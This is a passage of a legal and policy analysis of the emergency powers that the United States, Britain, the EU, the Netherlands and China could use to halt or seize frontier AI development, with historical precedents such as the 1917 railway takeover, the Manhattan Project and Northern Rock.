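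Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips would reach it, which is a small cluster for frontier training. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on such a customer after the chips arrive. Centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

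The bureau released this rule on 16 November and it took effect on 19 November, with public comments to follow. Officials can act even faster by writing to a single company. In August 2022 the bureau sent Nvidia a letter that immediately required a licence for certain chips. Export control law is also exempt from the usual public comment requirements and the standard form of court review, but a company can still argue that the rule violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute.

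The Commerce Department can control how a data centre in Malaysia uses American chips years after their sale. It has no comparable power over a data centre in Texas, because a chip that stays in the United States is never exported. In the 90-day example, export controls could stop developers from moving their runs to foreign data centres, but they could not stop the runs at home.

Export controls could affect a domestic training run in one indirect way. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident or has similar protected status. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers. If the department put training methods on its control list, those researchers would need licences to keep working on them, and a run might slow down or stall. The American staff could continue, though, so this would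 be closer to disrupting a company's staffing than to halting the run.

Export law could also cover model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) placed a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed the control. A later administration could restore the control, but it would not apply to weights developers had already published for anyone to download.

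### Acting without a statute

A president who found no suitable law could claim that the Constitution itself gave him the power. The leading case against that claim is *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952).

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. President Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger the troops. Hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered Charles Sawyer, his commerce secretary, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies' own managers went on running them, under Sawyer's orders. Truman could have used a 1947 labour law to seek a court order delaying the strike for up to 80 days, but he relied instead on his general powers as chief executive and commander in chief. When Congress wrote that law, it considered and rejected a power to seize plants during strikes. The Supreme Court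 ruled against Truman by six votes to three, and he returned the mills.

Courts have since relied most on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who graded presidential power by its relation to the will of Congress:

- With Congress's express or implied authority, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
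- If he acts against Congress's express or implied will, his power is at its "lowest ebb". A court can uphold him only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson placed the steel seizure at the lowest ebb of presidential power. If a president seized an AI developer by order alone, the developer would argue that this seizure belonged there too, because Congress let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act expire in 1953. The government would reply that the 1953 decision did not concern AI, and that Congress has never considered whether the state may take over a developer. That would put the seizure in the zone of twilight, where a judge convinced of the danger might allow it.

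The government's reply is weaker if Congress has voted on such a power and rejected it. Legislators who favour emergency powers over AI therefore take a risk when they force a vote they expect to lose, because defeat could leave the president with less authority than if Congress had not voted.

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 may supply the missing authority in one narrow situation. It lets the president place a compulsory order for military supplies and take possession of the plant if its owner refuses. Lawyers would dispute whether a model or a data centre fits a law about articles, materials and plants. If it does, section 18 could support the seizure of a developer that refused to supply the armed forces, but not a general halt.

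The 90-day order would let the developers keep their property, but it faces the same objection as a seizure, because forbidding a lawful business activity is normally a job for Congress. A war abroad might not strengthen the president's case much, since Jackson refused to let the president expand his control over domestic industry by sending troops overseas.

### The 2026 ruling on emergency tariffs

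President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs, including a duty of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" importation does not include the power to impose tariffs.

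The six justices in the majority agreed that a tariff is a tax, that Congress names duties explicitly when it lets the president set them, and that no earlier president had read IEEPA as granting this power. They disagreed about the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear wording before accepting that Congress has delegated a power of vast economic and political importance. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine, while Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough.

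Roberts also wrote that emergency statutes are not exempt from the doctrine. Only three justices joined that part of the opinion, but a majority had rejected almost the same argument in 2023, when the Court struck down Biden's cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. A president ordering a halt would probably lose the argument that emergency laws should be read broadly because they are meant for emergencies.

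The ruling does not affect IEEPA's ordinary uses. The Court described blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as the kind of action the statute is for, so lawyers defending a halt would find it easier than Trump's lawyers did to show that the statute's verbs cover the action. They would have trouble with the foreign property interest requirement, which they would have to stretch to cover domestic computers. The lack of any precedent and the amount of money at stake would also count against them. Mark and Scher conclude that the doctrine will require new legislation before an agency can license AI development.

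Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented and would not have applied the doctrine in foreign affairs. A purely domestic halt would be hard to fit under that exception. The government could plausibly call the halt foreign policy if it carried out an agreement with China that both countries would stop training for 90 days. That argument might persuade the dissenters, but the government would still need two more votes.

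### Paying for what the state takes

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, even briefly. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court required the government to pay $2,241.26 to a company whose mine it had taken over in 1943 to avert a strike. Model weights probably count as property, because the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can. The developer's loss, and therefore the compensation owed, might be modest if officials copied the weights and kept them secure, but could be enormous if the copy leaked.

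A halt would cost the government much less than a seizure. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to mines more useful to the war. The owners sued for compensation and lost in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) because the government had neither occupied nor used the mines. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Under these precedents, developers would probably receive no compensation for 90 days of idle chips, which gives a president worried about cost a reason to prefer a halt.

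A claim for compensation would rarely stop either kind of order. The company normally has to comply and sue for money afterwards.

### Free speech, code and weights

Developers would also invoke the First Amendment. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed that his source code was speech, and so did an appeals panel in 1999. The appeals court withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, but it never did, so the decision is not binding precedent. Two other appeals courts have since held that code can be protected speech, while allowing the government to regulate what code does when it runs.

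Mark and Scher apply this to AI by asking whether people use the material to communicate with each other. Training algorithms are probably protected because engineers read, discuss and teach them. Nobody reads billions of weights for the ideas in them, and Mark and Scher compare weights to the machine-readable code that the appeals panel left outside its ruling. They think a model's output is probably protected as the speech of the person using it.

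The form of the order therefore matters, because classifying AI research would stop scientists from publishing, and courts presume such prior restraints unconstitutional. According to Mark and Scher, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The closest precedent is from 1979, when a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

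The 90-day halt would restrict the operation of machines but leave everyone free to publish. A developer could argue that stopping a training run is like shutting down a printing press before it has printed anything. That comparison is strongest if the order singles out models for what they might say, and weak if the order is based on the size of the run or on a tested ability to attack computer networks. Speech claims are therefore a more serious obstacle to secrecy orders than to a halt.

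### How fast a court could act

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, usually for up to 14 days, and follow it with an injunction that lasts until trial. In practice, how quickly courts act has varied widely.

| Presidential order | First nationwide court order against it | Supreme Court ruling | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 8 April 1952 | About three weeks | 55 days | An appeals court let the seizure continue |
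| Travel ban, 27 January 2017 | 7 days | None on this version | The ban stayed blocked and Trump replaced it |
| Worldwide tariffs, 2 April 2025 | 56 days | 324 days | An appeals court let the tariffs continue |

If a legal challenge moved at the pace of the tariff case, a 90-day halt would end more than seven months before the final ruling. At the faster pace of the steel case, almost two thirds of the halt would have passed by then. The most important question would therefore be whether the order stayed in force during the litigation, and a few judges would decide that in the first week or two, on little evidence. Since 2025 the Supreme Court has limited injunctions that protect people who have not sued, but this would make little difference here because there are few frontier developers and all of them can afford lawyers.

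Judges deciding whether to suspend an order weigh the harm on each side as well as the law. The developer would argue that it could never recover a lost lead. The government would argue that a paused training run can resume from its last saved state, while the release of a dangerous model cannot be undone. If every domestic competitor must also stop, the developer could lose its lead only to foreign rivals, and its case for urgent relief looks weaker.

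A president might also avoid taking any action that a court could suspend. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that Trump's executive order on AI rests on broad executive discretion and is intended to bypass judicial accountability. A developer that depends on government contracts and export licences may comply with a request it could have defeated in court.

### Whether judges defer in a real emergency

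Many lawyers expect judges to defer to the executive when the danger is serious. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made the fullest case for this view in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), arguing that judges do defer in emergencies, and should, because they know less than the executive and act more slowly. There is plenty of evidence that judges defer. The Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1944. In 2008 it lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training because lower courts had given too little weight to the judgment of senior officers.

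The record is less one-sided than these cases suggest. Truman lost during the Korean War. In *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (2005), Lee Epstein and colleagues analysed six decades of civil liberties cases and found that wars made the justices more likely to rule against rights claims in cases unrelated to the war, but found no such effect in cases about the war itself.

The argument for deference is also weaker for AI. Judges defer to generals partly because nobody else in the courtroom knows as much about the enemy. In a dispute over halting a training run, the developer would know more about the model than the government and could call its own experts to dispute the official assessment. The litigation over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk is an early test of how much weight judges give to security claims about an AI company. Judges would be more likely to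 defer if the government had test results from an independent laboratory, or if some of the developers supported the halt.

The length of the order may matter as much as the evidence. During the pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned many evictions. In June 2021 the Supreme Court left the ban in place by five votes to four. Justice Kavanaugh, who cast a deciding vote, believed the agency had exceeded its authority but was willing to let the ban expire because it had only a few weeks left. The agency issued a new ban in August, and the Court blocked it that month. A first 90-day halt might likewise survive on doubtful legal authority because it was about to end. A president who tried to renew it would be much more likely to lose.

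## Emergency law in Britain, the European Union, the Netherlands and China

British ministers could act faster and go further than an American president, because Parliament has given them a general power to make emergency law. They mainly have to show that an emergency exists, while a president has to find a statute that authorises the order. The bigger problem for governments outside the United States is that most frontier developers are American and do most of their training there, so these governments have to work through whatever staff, data centres, customers or suppliers are on their territory.

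### Britain's 30-day regulations

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, under the heading *Emergency powers*, defines an emergency as any of the following:

- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare in the United Kingdom
- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to the environment there
- war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security

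"Damage to human welfare" covers only death, illness, injury, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption to communications, transport, health services or the supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel. The event may happen abroad.

Before making regulations, a minister must be satisfied that an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur", that the regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it, and that the need is urgent. Regulations are allowed even when another law could be used, if relying on that law would risk serious delay or might not work well enough. The regulations must also be proportionate and compatible with human rights law. Normally the monarch makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if that would take too long.

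Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do, including prohibiting specified activities, overriding other legislation and confiscating property "with or without compensation". On their face, these powers would let a minister stop a training run in a British data centre or seize a copy of a model's weights, using the kind of requisition power that Congress let lapse in 1953. Human rights law would probably still require compensation for most seizures. The regulations cannot ban strikes or conscript anyone into the armed forces, and the maximum penalty for disobeying them is three months in prison and a fine at the top of the magistrates' scale. In England and Wales that fine has been unlimited since 2015, so it could be large enough to matter to a big developer, unlike the $10,000 maximum under the Defense Production Act.

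The minister must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. If either House is due to be away for more than five days, it must return within five days. Even approved regulations lapse 30 days after the minister makes them. The minister can then make new ones, so a 90-day halt would take three sets of regulations, each with a vote in both Houses. Courts can strike the regulations down because they count as secondary legislation.

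### A model that has done no harm yet

Under the Act, an emergency is a situation that threatens serious damage, even if none has happened yet. A situation counts if it "may cause" one of the listed harms, such as disruption to the energy supply. If thieves copied the weights of a model that can disable power grids, an emergency would arguably already be occurring, even if nobody had run the stolen copy. If such a model were a week from the end of its training, ministers could argue that an emergency was about to occur.

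A model that can automate AI research is a harder case. Any deaths or blackouts would come from later models that do not yet exist, and a court might find that causal link too speculative to count as a threat of serious damage. The national security part of the definition is no easier to invoke, because it covers only war and terrorism. A sudden shift in the balance of power between states is much of what makes AI transformative, but it is not an emergency under the Act unless it also threatens one of the listed harms.

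British governments have also been reluctant to use Part 2. During the pandemic, which plainly met the definition, ministers relied instead on public health law and the Coronavirus Act 2020.

### Proposals for AI-specific powers

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, argued in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". According to Gevao's summary of its report in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the centre wants an AI bill that would let ministers obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models during a crisis. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. According to TIME, the centre's model could suit other countries that have little jurisdiction over the developers.

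The centre overstates the problem if it means that no such power exists, because emergency regulations could do all of these things. But the regulations don't help officials who need a developer's test results to find out whether there is an emergency, and they are poorly suited to measures that must last longer than a month or two.

Some members of Parliament have gone further. In spring 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, data-centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment in advance and rehearse its use. Ministers would give as much notice as possible, and an operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. In September the Liberal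 Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords (Kelly 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). That month Sobel also introduced ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom.

The government rejected the shutdown power. According to the BBC's account, carried in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), a Cabinet Office spokesperson objected that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is a good objection to the power as a defence against American superintelligence, but it does not address a model attacking British networks from a British data centre, the case in which the equipment and rehearsals would save the most time.

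Ministers have instead sought powers over the companies that use AI. Under amendments the government published in August, a senior minister could order companies in sectors such as energy, water, transport and health to stop buying a supplier's products, or to disable or remove those already installed. Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order. If the bill passes with these amendments, ministers could have a dangerous model removed from the electricity grid without having any authority over the American company that made it.

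A further amendment followed on 19 October, and people disagree about its scope. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations. In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that a foreign developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model, and that ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions. Both readings could be right, because a clause with a narrow purpose can still define broadly who it covers, but the later regulations will matter more than the clause itself.

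Britain's planning is at an early stage. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that officials were "developing our plans" for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. His statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), also says that the government had worked with developers and the US government to keep its AI Security Institute's access to models before release. This access is Britain's best source of warning, and it therefore depends on foreign goodwill. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that an incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

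### The EU's route to a recall

The European Union has the power Britain lacks, a standing law that applies to foreign developers. The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these rules. A case against a dangerous model would go roughly as follows:

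1. The AI Office learns of the model. A provider must notify it within two weeks of finding that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations in training, which is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. An independent scientific panel can also send the office an alert.
2. The Commission demands documents and information and sets a deadline for the reply.
3. If the reply is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk across the EU, it consults a board of member states and evaluates the model. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including the source code.
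4. The Commission tells the provider what it intends to order and normally gives it at least ten working days to respond. It can skip this wait in urgent cases.
5. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, if the evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding.
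6. A provider that refuses information, access or a required measure faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act sets few deadlines. If the Commission allowed two weeks for documents, took four weeks to evaluate the model and gave the provider ten working days to respond, the order would arrive after about eight weeks. That would use up the shortest lead in Greenblatt's Plan C. Officials could shorten the first two stages and skip the third, but the provider could then argue more strongly in the EU's courts that the decision was careless. The order stays in force during a court challenge unless a judge suspends it.

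The order also depends on the provider carrying it out, because the AI Office cannot switch off a model that runs on servers in Virginia. The real sanctions are the fine and the loss of the European market, which are heavy for an ordinary product but may not deter a company that believes it is months from superintelligence.

### What the AI Act leaves out

The Act's most important gap is that it does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the provider places it on the market. Its preamble adds that a provider's duties should not apply to a model it uses for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer whose unreleased model was automating AI research would argue that the model meets these conditions. On that reading, the Act would not apply at the threshold of transformative AI,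 but only once the developer began to sell the results.

The opposing argument starts from the duty to notify the AI Office, which can arise before training ends. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, so a provider that later sells the model has to manage its risks from then on. This argument is persuasive when the developer plans to sell the model but weak when it never means to. The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may produce the first ruling on how far the exemption goes.

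The exclusion for national security is clearer. The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it does not affect member states' responsibility for national security. If the US government took over a developer and reserved its best model for the armed forces, the Commission would probably lose whatever authority it had over that model.

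### Crisis powers written for shortages

The EU has two broader crisis laws, both mainly concerned with supply. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, responds to the border closures and competition for equipment seen during the pandemic. If the Commission proposes it, the Council, where member states' governments vote, can declare an emergency for up to six months at a time. The Commission can then ask companies to prioritise orders for essential goods. Companies may decline if they explain why, so this power is much weaker than an American priority order. The act leaves most semiconductor measures to the Chips Act of 2023, which allows compulsory priority orders in a chip shortage. Those orders can go only to plants that accepted this possibility in return for special status or public support. TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips in Taiwan,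 so few such orders would affect frontier training.

Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is vaguer and more powerful. It lets the Council adopt, by a qualified majority and without the European Parliament's consent, measures "appropriate to the economic situation", especially when supplies run short. In September 2022, during the energy crisis, the Commission proposed capping the revenues of some electricity producers and taxing the extra profits of oil and gas companies. The Council adopted the regulation 22 days later, whereas ordinary EU laws often take two years.

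The Council could adopt a cap on computing power in European data centres just as quickly if enough governments wanted it. Lawyers would have to present the cap as a response to an economic problem, such as mass unemployment or an electricity shortage, because Article 122 does not mention safety or security. The European Parliament has already sued the Council for using Article 122 to set up a defence loan fund in 2025. It would probably challenge the cap too, but the cap would be in force while the judges considered the case.

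| Instrument | Who decides | Likely time to a binding order | What it could do about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Commission | About eight weeks, less if urgent | Restrict or recall a model on the EU market |
| Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | Council, then Commission | Weeks | Ask suppliers to put essential goods first |
| Article 122 | Council, on the Commission's proposal | About three weeks, on the 2022 example | Possibly cap or redirect computing power in the EU |

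### The Dutch order at Nexperia

A member state can act much faster than the EU, as the Netherlands did in autumn 2025. Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by China's Wingtech, makes cheap, basic chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On 30 September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency. No government was known to have used it this way before.

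For up to a year, the order required Nexperia to get the minister's approval to move assets, technology or staff or to make other major changes, and he could block or reverse decisions that threatened supply. It did not transfer ownership or put officials in charge of production. Karremans cited serious governance failures and the risk that Europe would lose the company's know-how. The day after the order, an Amsterdam court granted a request from other Nexperia managers to suspend the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder. The court soon placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares under independent management. These were separate proceedings under company law, and they gave the Dutch side more control than the minister's order did.

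China's commerce ministry retaliated on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package around 70% of the chips the company makes in Europe. The Chinese subsidiary told its staff to ignore instructions from the Netherlands. Carmakers had weeks of stock at most, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. After President Trump and President Xi met at the end of October, China began to allow exports for civilian use. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, 50 days after signing it, but the court's measures stayed in place. He called the suspension a gesture of goodwill after constructive talks.

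The law let the minister act quickly, but his order failed to secure the supply of chips because the packaging plant was in Dongguan, where he had no authority. The technology stayed in Europe, which was one of Karremans's aims, but China had shown that it could cause economic harm faster than the Netherlands could find another supplier. A government that took control of an AI developer would face a similar problem if the company's computing power, or a copy of its weights, were in another country.

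Britain had dealt with Nexperia more slowly and with less trouble. In November 2022, after a review of almost six months, ministers used the National Security and Investment Act 2021 to make the company sell most of a chip plant in Wales. The Act covers acquisitions, so it would be of little use against an AI developer that was not being acquired.

### What Chinese law provides, and what outsiders infer

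China's revised Emergency Response Law took effect on 1 November 2024. It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and threats to public order that happen suddenly and "cause or may cause" serious harm to society. The law has no separate category for AI, so officials would have to treat an AI incident as an accident or a threat to public order. Governments from the county level upwards can requisition equipment, facilities and premises, which they must return afterwards or pay for. They can also suspend business activities that might make the harm worse. The law calls for proportionate measures and requires officials to report their decisions to the local people's congress, but it has no equivalent to Britain's seven-day vote or 30-day lapse.

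According to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and national guidelines set out severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response. The article concludes that China has "recognised AI's catastrophic potential", but the listing does not establish this, since it could equally refer to deepfakes, data leaks or a chatbot that spreads banned political content. An emergency plan assigns tasks to officials but does not give them new legal powers.

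Other Chinese laws apply more directly to AI developers. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and regulators can order them to suspend a service. The 2023 rules on generative AI exempt models that a company builds and uses without offering them to the public, which leaves much the same gap as the EU's research exemption. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist intelligence work and could support a demand for model weights.

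Outsiders generally assume that none of these texts matters much, because the Communist Party could halt a developer with an informal order. Other industries offer good evidence for this. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due. In July 2021 they removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores within days of its listing in New York. The Party also has committees inside large companies, and the state holds small stakes with special rights in some of them.

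These cases show that Chinese officials can stop a company within days. They provide less evidence about whether officials would recognize a dangerous model, or would choose to stop it while American developers carried on. The central government wants the country's AI industry to grow, and local governments compete to host it. Even if officials ordered a halt, they could not recall the models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and others have already published for anyone to download.

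### Who could reach whom

| Government | Developers within reach | Part of the chip supply within reach | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Google DeepMind's London staff, and any model running in a British data centre | Arm's chip designs, through export controls | A day, then a vote within about a week |
| EU | Any company selling a general-purpose model in Europe | A few European chip plants | Three to eight weeks |
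| Netherlands | Companies on Dutch soil | ASML's chip-making machines | A day for an order, much longer for its effects |
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese developers | Huawei's chips, rare earths and much chip packaging | Probably days, by inference from Ant and Didi |

Of these four jurisdictions, only China can directly halt near-frontier developers that do most of their work on its territory. Britain could disrupt Google DeepMind by ordering its London researchers to stop work, but Google could continue with its American staff and data centres. The EU can reach more frontier developers than Britain, but only through their European sales. Those sales matter enough to developers that they still release most models there on time despite the extra regulation. Smith cites research which found that they delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU compared with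 the United States.

The Netherlands has the most control over hardware. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government already licenses its exports. Blocking exports of new machines would take a year or more to reduce the supply of chips. Withholding spare parts and maintenance would reduce it sooner, probably within months. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Doing so would halt production on those machines almost immediately, but it is untested whether a Dutch minister could lawfully order this in an AI emergency. None of these measures would remove the chips developers already have, so existing data centres could keep running.

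## How past emergency takeovers and crash programmes went

A government can get legal control of a company within days. It usually takes much longer to decide to do so, and sometimes longer again to get anything useful out of the company. Five cases show where the time goes:

- the American railways, which the federal government ran from December 1917 to March 1920
- the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs
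- Northern Rock, a bank that Britain nationalized in 2008
- the ventilators that General Motors built in 2020
- Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme

Only the railways and Northern Rock were takeovers in the strict sense. The Manhattan Project created a new industry, and in the two pandemic cases the state bought from companies that stayed in private hands.

| Case | Legal basis | Warning to decision | Decision to legal control | Control to useful output |
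|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | A clause in a 1916 Army spending law | 264 days | 2 days | About four months |
| Manhattan Project | War powers and contracts | 980 days | 92 days | 1,033 days |
| Northern Rock | A new Act of Parliament | 156 days | 5 days | No gap, as the bank never closed |
| GM ventilators | Defense Production Act, Title I | 14 days | 12 days | 9 days |
| Operation Warp Speed | Contracts, with priority ratings for suppliers | 63 days | No takeover | 213 days from launch |

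Depending on the case, the "warning" is America's entry into the First World War, President Roosevelt's first briefing on a possible atomic bomb, the announcement of Northern Rock's emergency loan, or the national emergency declared on 13 March 2020. "Useful output" means freight moving freely, the first nuclear test, the first ventilator delivered, or the first vaccination outside a trial. Other start and end dates would be defensible and could change some of the figures by weeks or months.

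### The railways

The railway companies first tried to coordinate wartime traffic themselves through a Railroads' War Board, but EBSCO's *The Use of US Railroads During Wartime* describes how hard it was to manage so many competing lines as one system. In December 1917 their regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, told Congress that voluntary efforts might never be enough. According to the magazine *Financial History* (2024), the commission proposed that Congress either suspend most antitrust law so that the companies could operate as one, or have the government take possession of them. A president facing AI developers would have a similar choice between a section 708 agreement and a seizure.

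President Wilson chose to take over the railroads. He did not need a new law, because the 1916 Act, quoted in his proclamation on govinfo, let the president "take possession and assume control" of transport systems in wartime. He announced the takeover on 26 December and it took effect two days later, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*. William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary and Wilson's son-in-law, ran the system. Congress settled the terms afterwards in the Federal Control Act, which the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* dates to 21 March 1918. It guaranteed the owners their average earnings from the three years before the war, so they had little reason to fight the takeover.

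The trains did not start running properly at once. Three weeks after the takeover, coal was so short that the government closed most factories east of the Mississippi for five days. Freight was moving better by spring, partly because the weather was milder. The government also ordered more than 100,000 new cars and 1,930 engines, according to *U.S. government takes over control of nation's railroads*, but the first of the engines did not leave the factory until July 1918. The early gains must have come from using existing equipment differently, for example by cutting passenger trains to make room for freight. A state that pooled several AI developers' chips could hope for the same kind of gain without waiting for new data centres.

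### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the precedent people cite most often when they call for a government AI programme. It was also the slowest of the five cases, mainly because officials spent nearly three years deciding whether a bomb was feasible.

In October 1939 the economist Alexander Sachs briefed Roosevelt on a letter in which Albert Einstein warned that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible. Roosevelt set up a committee within days. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the Energy Department's official history, the committee received its first money, $6,000 for materials, in February 1940. Through 1939 and 1940 most of the research took place in university laboratories, and private foundations paid for most of it.

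The delay was due partly to scientific doubt, not only to negligence. The physicist Enrico Fermi, who was running the most important experiments, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. The science administrator Vannevar Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review in 1941, and its report of 17 May predicted no bomb before 1945. A second review in July also found no immediate applications that could be promised. Opinion changed later that month, when a British committee reported that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb and that one could be ready in about two years.

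Roosevelt then committed himself in stages. In October 1941 he told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but to come back to him before starting production. He approved the Army's role in construction on 17 June 1942. Friction between the Army and the scientists followed for three months. The Nuclear Museum attributes it to there being no one who could settle disagreements, which also made it harder to get a high priority for scarce materials. The Army put Leslie Groves in charge on 17 September, and within two days he had secured both the top priority rating and the site for the main uranium plants in Tennessee. The first test took place on 16 July 1945.

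The beginning of this history most resembles the situation with AI. Experts disagreed about whether a powerful technology was near, and the government kept asking for reviews until one included a quantity and a date. Governments decided faster in the other four cases, where the emergency was obvious, with freight stuck in the yards, savers queuing outside a bank or patients short of ventilators.

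The analogy with the Manhattan Project is much weaker for what came next, when the state's main contribution was to build enormous factories that no company had a commercial reason to build. AI developers already have the equivalent in their data centres, and the largest technology companies each spend more on these in a year than the whole Manhattan Project cost, adjusted for inflation. The project also had a fixed goal and a test that would show whether it had succeeded, whereas there is no agreed test for whether transformative AI has been built safely.

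Secrecy would also be harder with AI. In 1940 Bush could block further articles on uranium because the field was small, whereas AI researchers have already published most of their basic methods. The race with Germany that justified the Manhattan Project was also partly imaginary. Gosling writes that German scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, but the Allies did not learn this until 1944.

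### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, relied on borrowing from other financial institutions, which dried up in August 2007. On 14 September it announced an emergency loan from the Bank of England, and savers withdrew £4.6 billion over the next few days. The Treasury stopped the run on 17 September by guaranteeing deposits, so the most urgent part of the crisis was over before the state owned the bank.

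It then took five months to settle who should own the bank. According to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), Britain had neither a law that allowed nationalization nor a draft of one. Officials began work on public ownership that September, and by mid-December ministers had a bill ready to put to Parliament. They chose to try another round of bidding instead, because they still hoped for a private buyer and feared that nationalization would damage London's reputation. European state-aid rules finally forced a choice by requiring the Treasury to submit a restructuring plan by March.

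Ministers announced on 17 February 2008 that they would nationalise Northern Rock. Parliament passed the Banking (Special Provisions) Act in three days, and the government took ownership of the bank's shares on 22 February. By 26 February the bank had a new chairman and had removed several directors.

The delay allowed Northern Rock to issue £1.8 billion of "Together" mortgages while it depended on public support. These mortgages let people borrow up to 125% of a home's value, though about £1 billion of the lending honoured earlier commitments. At the end of 2008, Together mortgages, old and new, made up around 30% of the bank's mortgage book but three quarters of its repossessions. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the Treasury had taken too long to nationalize the bank (Johnstone, 2012, *Treasury too slow to buy up Northern Rock, says PAC*).

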